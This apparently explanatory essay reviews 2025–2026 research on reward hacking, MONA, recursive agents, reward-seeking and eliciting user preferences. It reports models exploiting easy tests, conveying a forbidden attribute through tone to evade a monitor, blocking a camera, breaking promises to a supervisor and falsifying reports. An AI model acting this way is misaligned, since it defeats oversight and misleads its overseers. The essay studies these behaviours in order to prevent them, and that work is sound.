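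$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what might happen next and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. MONA maximises only

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Suppose the overseer of the nut-warning task adds half a point for tests that include recipes without nuts. Varied tests then earn 1.5 points at the first step and easy tests earn 1. If the overseer never thinks of this problem, both earn 1, and training still gives the agent no reason to prefer the easy ones.

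MONA is aimed at multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through undesired behaviour that takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. With MONA they don't have to notice it, because the reward from a later step isn't used to train the earlier step that made it possible. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later situation and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only its current reward and approval.

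The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first two, they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether a step got credit for later rewards.

The first task, the one behind the nut example, was to write tests for a programming problem and then write code that passes them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests and code that exploited them. Its measured reward was high, but the code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. It wasn't rewarded for thorough tests either, so it seems to have done better mainly because training did not push it towards easy ones. The prompt told the model it was a bad programmer,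 to leave room for improvement, and Farquhar and colleagues think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. Given two applications that differed only in whether the applicant was Welsh or English, it described the same finances more doubtfully for the English one. When the researchers changed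 only the nationality, its accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as was possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its accuracy.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinarily trained model still conveyed nationality indirectly, through tone. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, so it rarely stated it openly during training.

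The third setting was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected this. An agent that planned far enough ahead could block the camera with a box and then collect the reward for pushing in both, but the MONA agent did not. The researchers varied how many future steps the agent considered and how much random error the overseer's approval contained. When the approval was less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to finish the task. But even with a lot of error, they found a range of steps for which it finished the task without blocking the camera.

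### What MONA costs and what it needs

A MONA agent will almost by definition earn less measured reward than an ordinary one. Some of the lost reward comes from cheating, but some would come from good ideas that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. No human overseer would have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned to play it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA for the systems of the time, and to improve their monitoring first. They suggested making an exception when even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them.

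The overseer must also judge a step without seeing its results. In the safest version, she approves a step only if it would help her finish the task herself, which restricts the agent to plans she could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for her to judge whether the step looks useful given that the agent will continue, since people can evaluate many plans they couldn't have made. The owner of the recipe site would struggle with both because she can't tell whether a database change will make deletion easier to get right next week. Another person or model would have to judge for her.

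Showing the overseer what happens next can bring hidden signals back. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by letting a fixed model make the decision from each summary and using the result as the approval. The trained model soon learned to put nationality into the tone again, and the fixed model responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues expect a similar problem if the overseer consults a prediction market, because traders who spot the hidden signal will correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the signal is improper.

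MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. The model can still write code that recognises each test and returns a stored answer. The protection therefore depends on the designers splitting the task into steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

### When the model chooses its own subtasks

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what counted as a step. Many agents can now split a task themselves and pass the parts to copies of the same model, which can split their parts further. Each copy starts with a fresh context (the text a model can take into account at once), so together they can handle more text than one could.

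Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a model to do this well. If $X$ is a subtask, $C(X)$ is the set of subtasks that the agent working on $X$ hands out, and $s$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well an agent did its own subtask, the reward is

$$R(X) = s(X) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|C(X)|} \sum_{c \in C(X)} s(c)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the size of an agent's bonus for delegating subtasks that its helpers complete. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and two of three helpers succeeding, the agent earns $1 + 0.4 \times 2/3$, or about 1.27, if it completes the whole task and about 0.27 if it fails. This amounts to outcome supervision applied to every subtask. It gives much more detailed feedback than a single reward for the whole task, but a program or another model still has to decide whether each subtask succeeded.

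The largest gains came in a crafting game, where players make items from ingredients that they may have to make first. After training on tasks of medium difficulty, the recursive agent solved 88% of the hard ones, while an agent working alone solved 20%. On questions that required a chain of web searches, the recursive agent solved 40% and the lone agent 24%, though there were only 50 test questions. The recursive agent also took about 18 times as long on the questions that both solved. Separate rewards for the subtasks seem to have helped. In a shorter comparison using the crafting game, the success rate was 89% with separate rewards and 79% when every helper received the reward for the whole task.

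When Gandhi and colleagues based the bonus on the number of successful helpers rather than their average success, the model launched large numbers of helpers on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success on the real task collapsed. Using the average removed the reason to launch extra helpers, though an agent could presumably still raise its average by delegating only easy work. In two of their three main experiments, including the crafting game, they set the bonus to zero because the model already delegated enough.

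### Solved subtasks and the right subtasks

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* that rewarding solved subtasks doesn't show whether they were the right subtasks to create. An agent asked to make the recipe site safe might delegate password rules, backups and spam protection. Its helpers could do all three perfectly while nobody considers recipes with dangerous canning advice. The objection is a little too strong against Gandhi and colleagues, who also reward the parent for its own success, which depends on how it split the task. But that reward doesn't show which of the parent's decisions helped.

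Lyu and colleagues give the same model three separate training signals:

- **For solving a subtask:** Before a helper starts, its parent writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for success. Another run of the model applies the rubric afterwards. If the helper finishes, fully meets a criterion with weight 0.7 and half meets one with weight 0.3, it earns 0.85.
- **For writing rubrics:** The system runs the same subtask several times, and a program or an outside model decides which attempts succeeded. The rubric earns a higher reward the more reliably it scores the successes above the failures.
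- **For splitting the task:** If the whole task succeeds, each act of delegation earns a reward equal to its share of the tree's leaves, which are the subtasks that nobody split further. Delegating work that ends in six of ten leaves earns 0.6. If the whole task fails, it earns nothing.

The parent has to write the rubric in advance so that it can't fit the criteria to what the helper did. The second signal is there because the same model writes the rubrics and does the work, so training on task rewards alone could make the rubrics more generous without making the work better.

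The researchers used the crafting game at different difficulty levels and a simulated world in which several agents must coordinate. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Crafting game | Coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Gandhi and colleagues | 68.9 | 51.9 |
| Scores from untrained rubrics | 72.3 | 51.1 |
| Scores from trained rubrics | 74.8 | 60.3 |
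| Trained rubrics and reward for splitting | 74.3 | 65.1 |

Most of the improvement came from training the model to write better rubrics. On the coordination tasks, the full method also consulted the outside judge about a quarter as often as Gandhi and colleagues' method did. The reward for splitting made no clear difference in the crafting game. On the hardest coordination tasks it raised success from 5.4% to 22.9%, but on medium ones success fell from 92.6% to 85.0%. It also brought no improvement when added to the earlier method without rubrics. These results come from one small model on two synthetic benchmarks, so the evidence for rewarding the split itself is still weak.

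Counting leaves is also a crude way to find the right subtasks. In a successful project, six leaves spent on animated menus would receive six times the reward of one spent on checking the canning advice. Lyu and colleagues suggest weighting the leaves, since some may matter more than others, but developers would still need a way to set the weights. The reward also depends on an automatic verdict on the whole task. That verdict is simple in the crafting game, where the agent either makes the item or doesn't, but on the recipe site it would miss any requirement that nobody had thought to check.

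### When approval becomes the target

All these methods depend on a grader, the person, program or model that scores the work. A model may learn to pursue the grader's approval, for its own sake or as a means to something else, instead of what the approval is supposed to represent. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In their example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray piece of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

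Reward-seeking is usually much harder to spot, because as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a model that follows their intentions do the same thing. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers in which, for example, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Neither set of documents described how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

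If $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the opposing party and $f$ is a feature of the code, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often the model's code has the feature when the model believes the grader wants it and the other party doesn't. The second is how often it does when those preferences are swapped. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The opposing party is needed because a model that learned only what the grader liked might reasonably assume users liked it too. The researchers also kept the claims out of the prompt because a capable model might recognise them as a test and respond to that.

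They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training. The gaps between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to whatever it read. On two of the four main sets, the growth was smaller and less certain.

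The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning from the documents that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate before reading any of the documents was already close to 87%, so learning that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty made little difference. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

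To check the measure, the researchers applied it to models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. This training raised the average gap on one coding feature from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less strongly. The researchers also trained models to each please one party, and the measure usually identified that party. It failed on three of four sets of tasks for the model trained to please users, possibly because the original model already somewhat favoured the grader.

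These results cover mostly short coding tasks and a single training run, and the late version of o3 was not the one OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues suspect that rewarding outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking, but they did not compare the run with one that rewarded steps. Process supervision might help by bringing what the grader rewards closer to what the developers want. It would also give the model many more judgements to learn from about what the grader rewards.

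MONA deals with only part of this problem. It removes the benefit of setting up a favourable judgement later, but the agent still gains from anything that raises its approval now, including misleading the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues also note that a model may pursue longer schemes because of traits it acquired elsewhere in training, even if MONA never rewards them. And if an agent leaves the recipe site owner's photographs alone only because it expects a reviewer to look, approving each careful step will not reveal what it would do when it believes nobody is checking.

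## Can questions about parts of a task draw out what a person wants?

Better rewards cannot supply a preference nobody has expressed. If the owner of the recipe site never says what should happen to a departing cook's recipes, even an agent that follows her instructions perfectly has to guess. Zhou and colleagues designed the requirement tree in their method, Scalable Interactive Oversight, to draw out such preferences before any building starts.

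### From one sentence to a requirement tree

The method produces a requirements document, which describes in ordinary language what a website should do. A coding agent can then build the site from it. The model begins with a one-sentence request and drafts a requirement tree with five main branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and security), user experience and business rules. Each branch divides until it reaches leaves, which are topics small enough for a short conversation. The model then repeats four steps:

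1. It takes the next unfinished leaf, completing one branch before it starts another.
2. It asks questions that the user can answer by choosing or ranking options. The user also states how confident they are, from 0 to 1.
3. It summarises the answers in a short note and adds the note to a store of preferences.
4. It reviews the tree in the light of that store, and may add, remove or change leaves it has not yet reached.

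When no leaves remain, a model writes the requirements document from the notes.

The user can also answer DontCare or DontKnow. DontCare means the topic is outside the user's concern, so the model skips it or tries another angle. DontKnow usually means the question was too technical, so the model explains more. In one case, the model asked how a site should set up its review process, and the user didn't know and perhaps didn't care. The model then asked a question a layperson can answer, which was whether the site should be relaxed and open or apply stricter safety measures.

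In a longer example, a user asked for a Spanish-language news site for readers in Peru and the rest of Latin America. The first leaf was about the site's position in the market. The model described three types of reader, and the user ranked professionals who follow current affairs first, with a confidence of 0.8. The model then offered four ways to compete for those readers, and the user picked data-driven journalism, with a confidence of 0.9. The model recorded both choices in a note and deleted a later leaf about market analysis. The note also included a slogan, "Verifiable truth. Every story backed by data", which the user had not suggested in either answer.

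The instructions for the fourth step require the model to keep finished leaves unchanged. A later answer can therefore change the remaining questions but not earlier decisions. This makes it harder to correct the early misunderstandings that Zhou and colleagues warn about.

### Sandwiching

Testing such a method requires knowing what the user really wanted. Zhou and colleagues use a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues first tried it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts, who could not do the task or judge the result alone, try to get good work out of the model without help from experts. Experts then score the result. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in when supervising a model that knows more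 than they do, except that here experts can detect their mistakes.

Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any doctor, and much outdated and false information too. The test would be whether people with no medical training could get the model to give only sound advice, without themselves consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, some from specialist exams and some about a 5,000-word story that participants had only five minutes to work on. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The results for each task came from only four people, because the researchers excluded a fifth person who did better unaided than the assistant did. The questions had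 known answers, so the researchers didn't need experts to score them.

A website has no answer key, so Zhou and colleagues made one. They collected the interface components of real websites and public information about them, and had a model write a requirements document for each. This hidden document served as the user's intent. DeepSeek-R1 played the user, with the whole document in its instructions and orders to answer as an entrepreneur who cannot code. Another model broke the hidden document into single requirements, and a judge model checked how many of them the new document satisfied:

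$$\text{alignment score} = \frac{\text{requirements satisfied}}{\text{requirements in the hidden document}}$$

A document that satisfies 24 of 40 requirements scores 0.6. The judge could also give half a point for a requirement that the document mentioned but described in too little detail.

In the main test, models filled both human roles. Three judge models agreed closely, with agreement scores between 0.87 and 0.90. Human annotators considered only 0.5% of the requirements unreasonable. These results are decent evidence that the scoring was consistent, but they don't show that an experienced web developer would have given the same scores.

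### Results on 37 websites

The test covered 37 websites and compared the requirement tree with two alternatives. In one, a coding tool wrote the document from the initial request without asking any questions. In the other, the model questioned the simulated user in free-form dialogue, without a tree.

| Model | Coding tool, no questions | Free-form dialogue | Requirement tree | Gain over coding tool | Gain over dialogue |
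|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 (Codex) | 0.503 | 0.670 | 39% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 (Claude Code) | 0.565 | 0.618 | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 (Gemini CLI) | 0.359 | 0.554 | 19% | 54% |

The paper's abstract reports a 54% improvement in alignment, as does the version listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. This is the largest of the six gains, and it comes from comparing 0.554 with 0.359, the score for free-form dialogue with Gemini. With both Gemini and Claude, free-form dialogue did worse than asking no questions, so a conversation with the user can make a document less faithful to what they want. One possible reason is that models lose track of what people tell them over many turns, and the tree's stored notes may guard against this.

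A further test on the first two branches, with GPT-5 asking the questions, supports this explanation. Questions with fixed options, but without the tree, improved the score for core functions by 4.7%. With the tree and its stored preferences, the score improved by 11.7%, even when a smaller model updated the tree. The record of earlier answers therefore seems to have mattered more than the easier question format.

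The benefit carried over to finished websites. When Claude Opus 4.5 built sites from the documents, the share of requirements the sites met, as judged by a model, rose from 0.338 without questions to 0.656 with the tree. Human judges, who scored only the sites that could be deployed, also rated the sites built with the tree higher.

Claude Code satisfied almost 60% of the hidden requirements after reading only a sentence or so, which complicates the case for the method. Much of what this test counts as the user's intent is therefore what a capable model would expect of any site of that kind. The requirements that reveal an individual's wishes are presumably among the rest, but the results don't show them separately.

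The score also doesn't penalise features nobody wanted. In one example, the model asked for the user's preferred payment method and the user picked Alipay. The final document listed five methods, including payment on delivery. Zhou and colleagues present this as balancing the user's preference with expertise, and many users would welcome the extra options. But a user who wanted only Alipay would have received the same document, and the alignment score would have been no lower.

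### How realistic were the users?

Unlike the owner of the recipe site, a simulated user had a complete specification in its instructions. It was instructed to treat that specification as covering everything it cared about, and to answer DontCare to anything else. The test therefore measures how well questions recover an existing specification, an easier task than helping somebody work out what they want.

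Zhou and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 for this role partly because Claude models and GPT-5 could not play a non-expert who says DontCare or DontKnow. They also gave human annotators a requirements document and a partial conversation, and asked them to answer the next question. Even with the intent written down, the annotators agreed on which option it implied only 72% of the time. When they agreed, DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 68% of the time.

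Only one real person took part, a hired non-expert who worked through 10 cases with GPT-5. The alignment score rose as the person answered more questions, and the person reported having detailed, in-depth control. But this user also worked from requirements the researchers had supplied. Zhou and colleagues state that the method is not meant for safety-critical work, which needs stronger guarantees and expert oversight.

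### Learning from "I don't care"

To train a questioning model on users' reactions, Zhou and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reward that falls when the user dismisses its questions:

$$r = -\frac{\text{number of DontCare replies}}{\text{number of replies}}$$

If the user answers DontCare to 3 of 12 questions, the reward is −0.25. Developers could collect this signal from ordinary users without knowing what those users wanted or paying an expert.

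Training on this reward alone raised the average alignment score from 0.527 to 0.536. With GPT-5 updating the tree and writing the document, the score rose from 0.616 to 0.629. The scores rose further, to 0.559 and 0.659, when training also rewarded notes and documents that matched the hidden intent. Conversations also became shorter. But the gains from user feedback alone were small, about 0.01, and in the first setting the scores for non-functional requirements and business rules, which the model had not trained on, fell slightly.

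The reward could also train a model not to ask questions that matter. A simulated user's preferences are fully defined, so a question it dismisses is a waste of time. But the recipe site's owner might dismiss a question about canning instructions because she has never heard of botulism. A model trained on her reaction would learn to stop raising the subject, even though she would care a great deal if she understood the danger.

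### Which question is worth asking?

The tree determines the topics, but the model still has to choose the questions. A standard approach is to pick the question that is expected to remove the most uncertainty. If $I$ is the person's intent and $P(i)$ is the probability the agent gives to each possibility, the uncertainty is the entropy

$$H(I) = -\sum_i P(i)\log_2 P(i)$$

This is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking, minus the average entropy that remains after each possible answer $a$:

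$$IG = H(I) - \sum_a P(a)\,H(I \mid a)$$

Suppose a cook closes her account on the site, and the agent considers four rules for her recipes equally likely: delete them at once, delete them after a month, keep them under her name, or keep them anonymously. The entropy of the agent's uncertainty is 2 bits.

- **"Should the site keep the recipes?"** Either answer leaves two equally likely rules, or 1 bit. The gain is $2 - 1 = 1$ bit.
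- **"Should the site keep the recipes under her name?"** A yes, with probability 1/4, settles the matter. A no leaves three rules, or 1.58 bits. The gain is $2 - \tfrac{3}{4} \times 1.58 = 0.81$ bits.

If the agent starts with the first question, it always needs two yes-or-no questions in total to identify the rule. If it starts with the second, it might need only one, but it needs 2.25 on average.

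Real requests rarely come with a list of possible intents, but *CLAIM* (2026) describes a way to estimate the gain from a question without one. A model generates several answers to the request, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups. It repeats this after each candidate question has been answered, and selects the question that reduces the entropy most. The selected questions then serve as training data.

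Information gain doesn't measure how much a mistake would matter. If the agent is 97% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question, asking it yields only 0.19 bits. That low figure justifies skipping a question about the colour of a button, but not a question about whether the agent may delete a folder of photographs. The calculation also covers only the intents the agent has thought of. If none of its four rules concerns other people's comments, the gain from asking about them appears to be zero.

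Questions take up the user's time too. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) represents a person's preferences as $n$ yes-or-no features. The assistant asks about $k$ of them and guesses the rest. The user benefits more when the result is closer to what they wanted and when they have fewer questions to answer. In a simple version where the features are unrelated and equally important, a question is worth asking only if the chance of guessing wrong, multiplied by the harm from a mistake, exceeds the burden of answering. If the features are related, a question can be worth more because its answer also improves the guesses about other features.

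### Rewarding questions that reveal the goal

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used this idea to train a small model to ask questions on behalf of an agent. Calculating the expected gain exactly would mean considering every goal a user might have and every answer they might give. But during training the researchers knew the true goal $G^*$, so they could measure how much an exchange raised the probability the model gave to it:

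$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $Q$ is the question, $A$ is the answer and $L$ is the length of the written goal. The reward is zero if the model asks nothing, and it can be negative if a question only adds distracting text. The reward goes up only if the right goal becomes more probable, whereas entropy can also fall when the model becomes more confident in the wrong goal.

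Deng and colleagues had the simulated user reveal details only when a question was specific and relevant. If it had revealed its goal in response to vague questions, the model could have earned the reward without learning to ask good ones.

In simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, the trained model's questions raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%. The model asked 1.2 questions per task but added a net of only 0.3 steps, because asking early sometimes saved the agent from wasted work. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate was 23.0%. Most of the gain came from the airline, which had only 50 tasks, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

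One of the agents, Qwen3-8B, succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without questions and 17.8% with the trained questioner. When the researchers instead trained the questioner on another model's ratings of how good its questions were, success fell to 13.2%, so a question can look sensible without being useful. When the agent received the customer's full intent at the start, it succeeded on 18.0% of tasks. The first questioner had therefore provided almost all the benefit of a complete specification, but the agent failed more than four-fifths of the tasks even when it knew what the customer wanted.

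As Deng and colleagues raised the limit on the number of questions, success rose to a peak and then levelled off or fell, especially on the airline tasks. They suggest that unnecessary exchanges fill the agent's context with distracting material. They also point out that their reward requires access to the true goal, whereas real users may give incomplete or ambiguous answers over several turns.

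### Asking in the right order

Some questions make sense only after others have been answered. Asking whether a traveller wants to go diving is pointless until the place and dates of the trip are settled. Liao, Liao and Zhao (2026) argue in *Prism* that most systems ignore these dependencies and leave users to work them out.

Prism first splits a request into elements and arranges them in layers, so that each element depends only on those in earlier layers. It asks independent questions together in one table, then moves to the next layer once the user has answered. For the recipe site, the model could ask about the colour scheme and posting rights together, but it should ask how to moderate strangers' recipes only after learning who may post. The layers come from a collection of 429 common types of request, such as planning a trip. GPT-4o proposed which elements had to come first, and people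 checked the proposals by looking for counterexamples. For an unfamiliar request, the model builds layers by imitating those of the most similar requests in the collection.

On requests whose parts depend on one another, Liao and colleagues measured a logical conflict rate of 11.5% for Prism and between 30% and 51.5% for three earlier methods built on the same model. The highest rate came from a method that puts its questions in a table regardless of their order. Prism also uncovered slightly more of what users wanted than the best of the three, 60.1% versus 57.1%.

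The order of questions affected the agent that then did the work. On complex requests, an agent that received only the original instruction created an average of 3.44 unnecessary subtasks. The average fell to 2.36 after a conversation with Prism. After a conversation with Mistral-Interact, an earlier method that asks questions one after another, it was 3.98, higher than with no conversation at all.

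In a study with 20 people, tasks took 34.8% less time with Prism than with Mistral-Interact, and participants rated Prism highest. The researchers interpret recordings of participants' brain activity as showing that Prism required the least mental effort. However, participants appear to have used Prism before the other systems, so tiredness may partly explain the differences in effort and ratings.

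### Training agents to ask

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the agent decides when to interrupt its work with a question. The researchers had a model rewrite precise programming and web research tasks as vague requests, and gave the precise versions to simulated users. They then trained a 36-billion-parameter model with rewards for completing the task, respecting how the user liked to communicate, and asking questions that were easy to answer.

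A question counted as low-effort if the precise request contained the answer, medium-effort if the user thought about it and could only say "I don't know", and high-effort if the user would have to do extra work, such as reading through code. The agent lost 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort question. It earned a bonus of 0.05 if every question was low-effort.

One of the tasks was to find which functions in a program needed changing. Training raised the score on vague requests from 38.6 to 56.3 out of 100, about level with GPT-5 at 55.8. Rewarding task success alone raised it just as much, to 56.8, so the other rewards did not make the agent better at this task. With those rewards, 76% of sessions required little effort from the user, compared with 42% without them. The trained agent asked a question in every session that began with a vague request, up from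 half before training, but seldom asked when the request was precise.

Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience use the agents, for 300 sessions in all. On average, they rated the trained model 3.75, its untrained version 3.45 and GPT-5 3.79. They considered the number of questions about right in 79% of sessions with the trained model, but often thought the other two asked too few. Some complained of excessive or generic questions, and of an agent that went round in circles when they could not supply a detail. With real people, the trained model also asked more high-effort questions than the other two, although training had penalised such questions. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference between simulated and real users.

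These participants could read the full description of the problem and even the correct fix, so, like the simulated customers and website owners, they already had an answer available when the agent asked. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) similarly assume that the answers already exist in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, which describes a training method for recommendation systems. They start with a completed user profile, remove the answers one at a time, and train a model to ask the questions that would restore them.

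### Do questions reveal a goal or help create it?

Psychologists have long doubted that people already have a complete set of preferences. According to *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995), two decades of research suggested that people often construct their preferences while being asked about them. The main evidence is preference reversal, in which two ways of asking that should be equivalent produce systematically different answers.

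In the classic case, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971, people consider two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people choose the first bet when asked which they would rather play, but put a higher price on the second when asked what each is worth. This violates procedure invariance, the principle that how people rank options should not depend on how they are asked. Slovic concludes that such results raise the question of how to define preferences and in what sense they exist.

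A requirement tree involves many choices of this kind. A model could ask the recipe site's owner whether quick publication or safety matters more, and she might choose safety. If it instead asked how long a cook should have to wait for a recipe to appear, she might say ten minutes, which is too short for anyone to check the recipe. Neither answer is obviously her real preference, and the requirement the model records would depend on which question it asked.

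The options can influence the answer too. In one session with Scalable Interactive Oversight, the hired person had to specify a tool that monitors how fast websites load. GPT-5 marked one option in each of three questions as recommended. For the style of alerts and the definition of "slow", the person replied "recommended". Deferring to the model may have been sensible, since it probably knew more about the subject. But the system then stored two of the model's judgements as the user's preferences, and later questions could build on them.

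None of the tests with simulated users could detect this influence, because the user's preferences were in a document that stayed the same whatever the model asked. A leading question could at worst produce a wrong answer about those preferences. A real person might change their mind to fit the question and feel satisfied with the result. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that agents optimised for personalised interaction might become manipulative.

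Some preferences are easier to shape than others. People already know whether they want water in their tea, and the wording of a question is unlikely to change their answer. For facts and firm limits like this, it makes sense to treat a question as a way to find an existing answer. But someone who has never thought about moderation has to form a view, and a good question can help her by explaining what would happen under each option.

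To check whether its questions are shaping the answers, a system could ask about an important choice in two different ways and show the person any conflict. Scalable Interactive Oversight rephrases a question when the user is unsure, but the wording can also affect a confident answer. The notes could also record which options the model recommended. If the owner accepts a recommendation to publish recipes without review, her acceptance is weak evidence of what she would have chosen if the model had recommended the opposite.

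## Do models hold on to a goal told in pieces?

Someone who answers a series of questions conveys their goal in pieces. The owner of the recipe site might say in one message who can post, in the next how moderation works, and ten messages later what happens to deleted accounts. The model then has to combine all these answers. Experiments since 2025 show that models often follow requirements much less well when they are spread over several messages than when they are given in one.

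### One instruction told in two ways

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took instructions from standard tests and cut them into pieces. One was a maths problem, slightly reworded here: Jay wants 60 snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will he need? In pieces, it becomes:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
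2. His opponent is his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60.
5. Every 15 minutes, 2 of them melt.

Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour to melting, so he gains a net 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers after the fourth piece will probably say three hours, and must replace that answer when a later piece mentions the melting.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. The model under test could answer several times and was scored on its best answer. As a control, the researchers also put all the pieces into one message as a list.

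The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising sets of about twenty documents. They ran each model ten times on each of about 600 instructions. On average, models kept 95% of their original score when they got the pieces as a list in one message, but 61% when the pieces were spread over several messages, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

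### Less able or less reliable?

A lower average can mean that a model can no longer do some tasks, or that it does them less consistently. Laban and colleagues separate the two. If $S$ is the set of scores, from 0 to 100, that a model gets over repeated attempts at one instruction, then

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

$A$ is the model's aptitude, or how well it does on a good run. $U$ is its unreliability, the gap between its scores on a good run and a bad one. Suppose two models both average 60 on ten instructions. One always solves six and never solves the other four, so its average aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The other solves each instruction in six runs out of ten, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 100.

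Spreading an instruction over several messages reduced aptitude by 16% on average and increased unreliability by 112%. The gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points. Stronger models were more reliable with single messages, but all the models were about equally unreliable over several messages. Reducing the randomness in how models choose words cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 on complete instructions. When the instruction came in pieces, unreliability stayed at about 30, because a tiny difference in an early reply can change all the later ones.

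The researchers cut each of 31 instructions into anything from two to eight pieces to test how much the number of pieces matters. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with the whole instruction, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. For GPT-4o-mini the figures were 32, 45 and 56. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces makes no major difference once there is more than one, although it seems to matter somewhat for GPT-4o. They chose only instructions with enough detail to fill eight pieces, which may be why unreliability rose so much with just two.

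### Early guesses and leftover assumptions

The researchers found that maths and programming conversations in which the model first attempted an answer during the first fifth scored 30.9 on average, while those in which it waited until the last fifth scored 64.4. This is a correlation, so harder problems could also have prompted earlier guesses, but the pattern fits the snowball example. A model that answers early has to invent the missing details, and it then tends to treat its inventions as part of the task.

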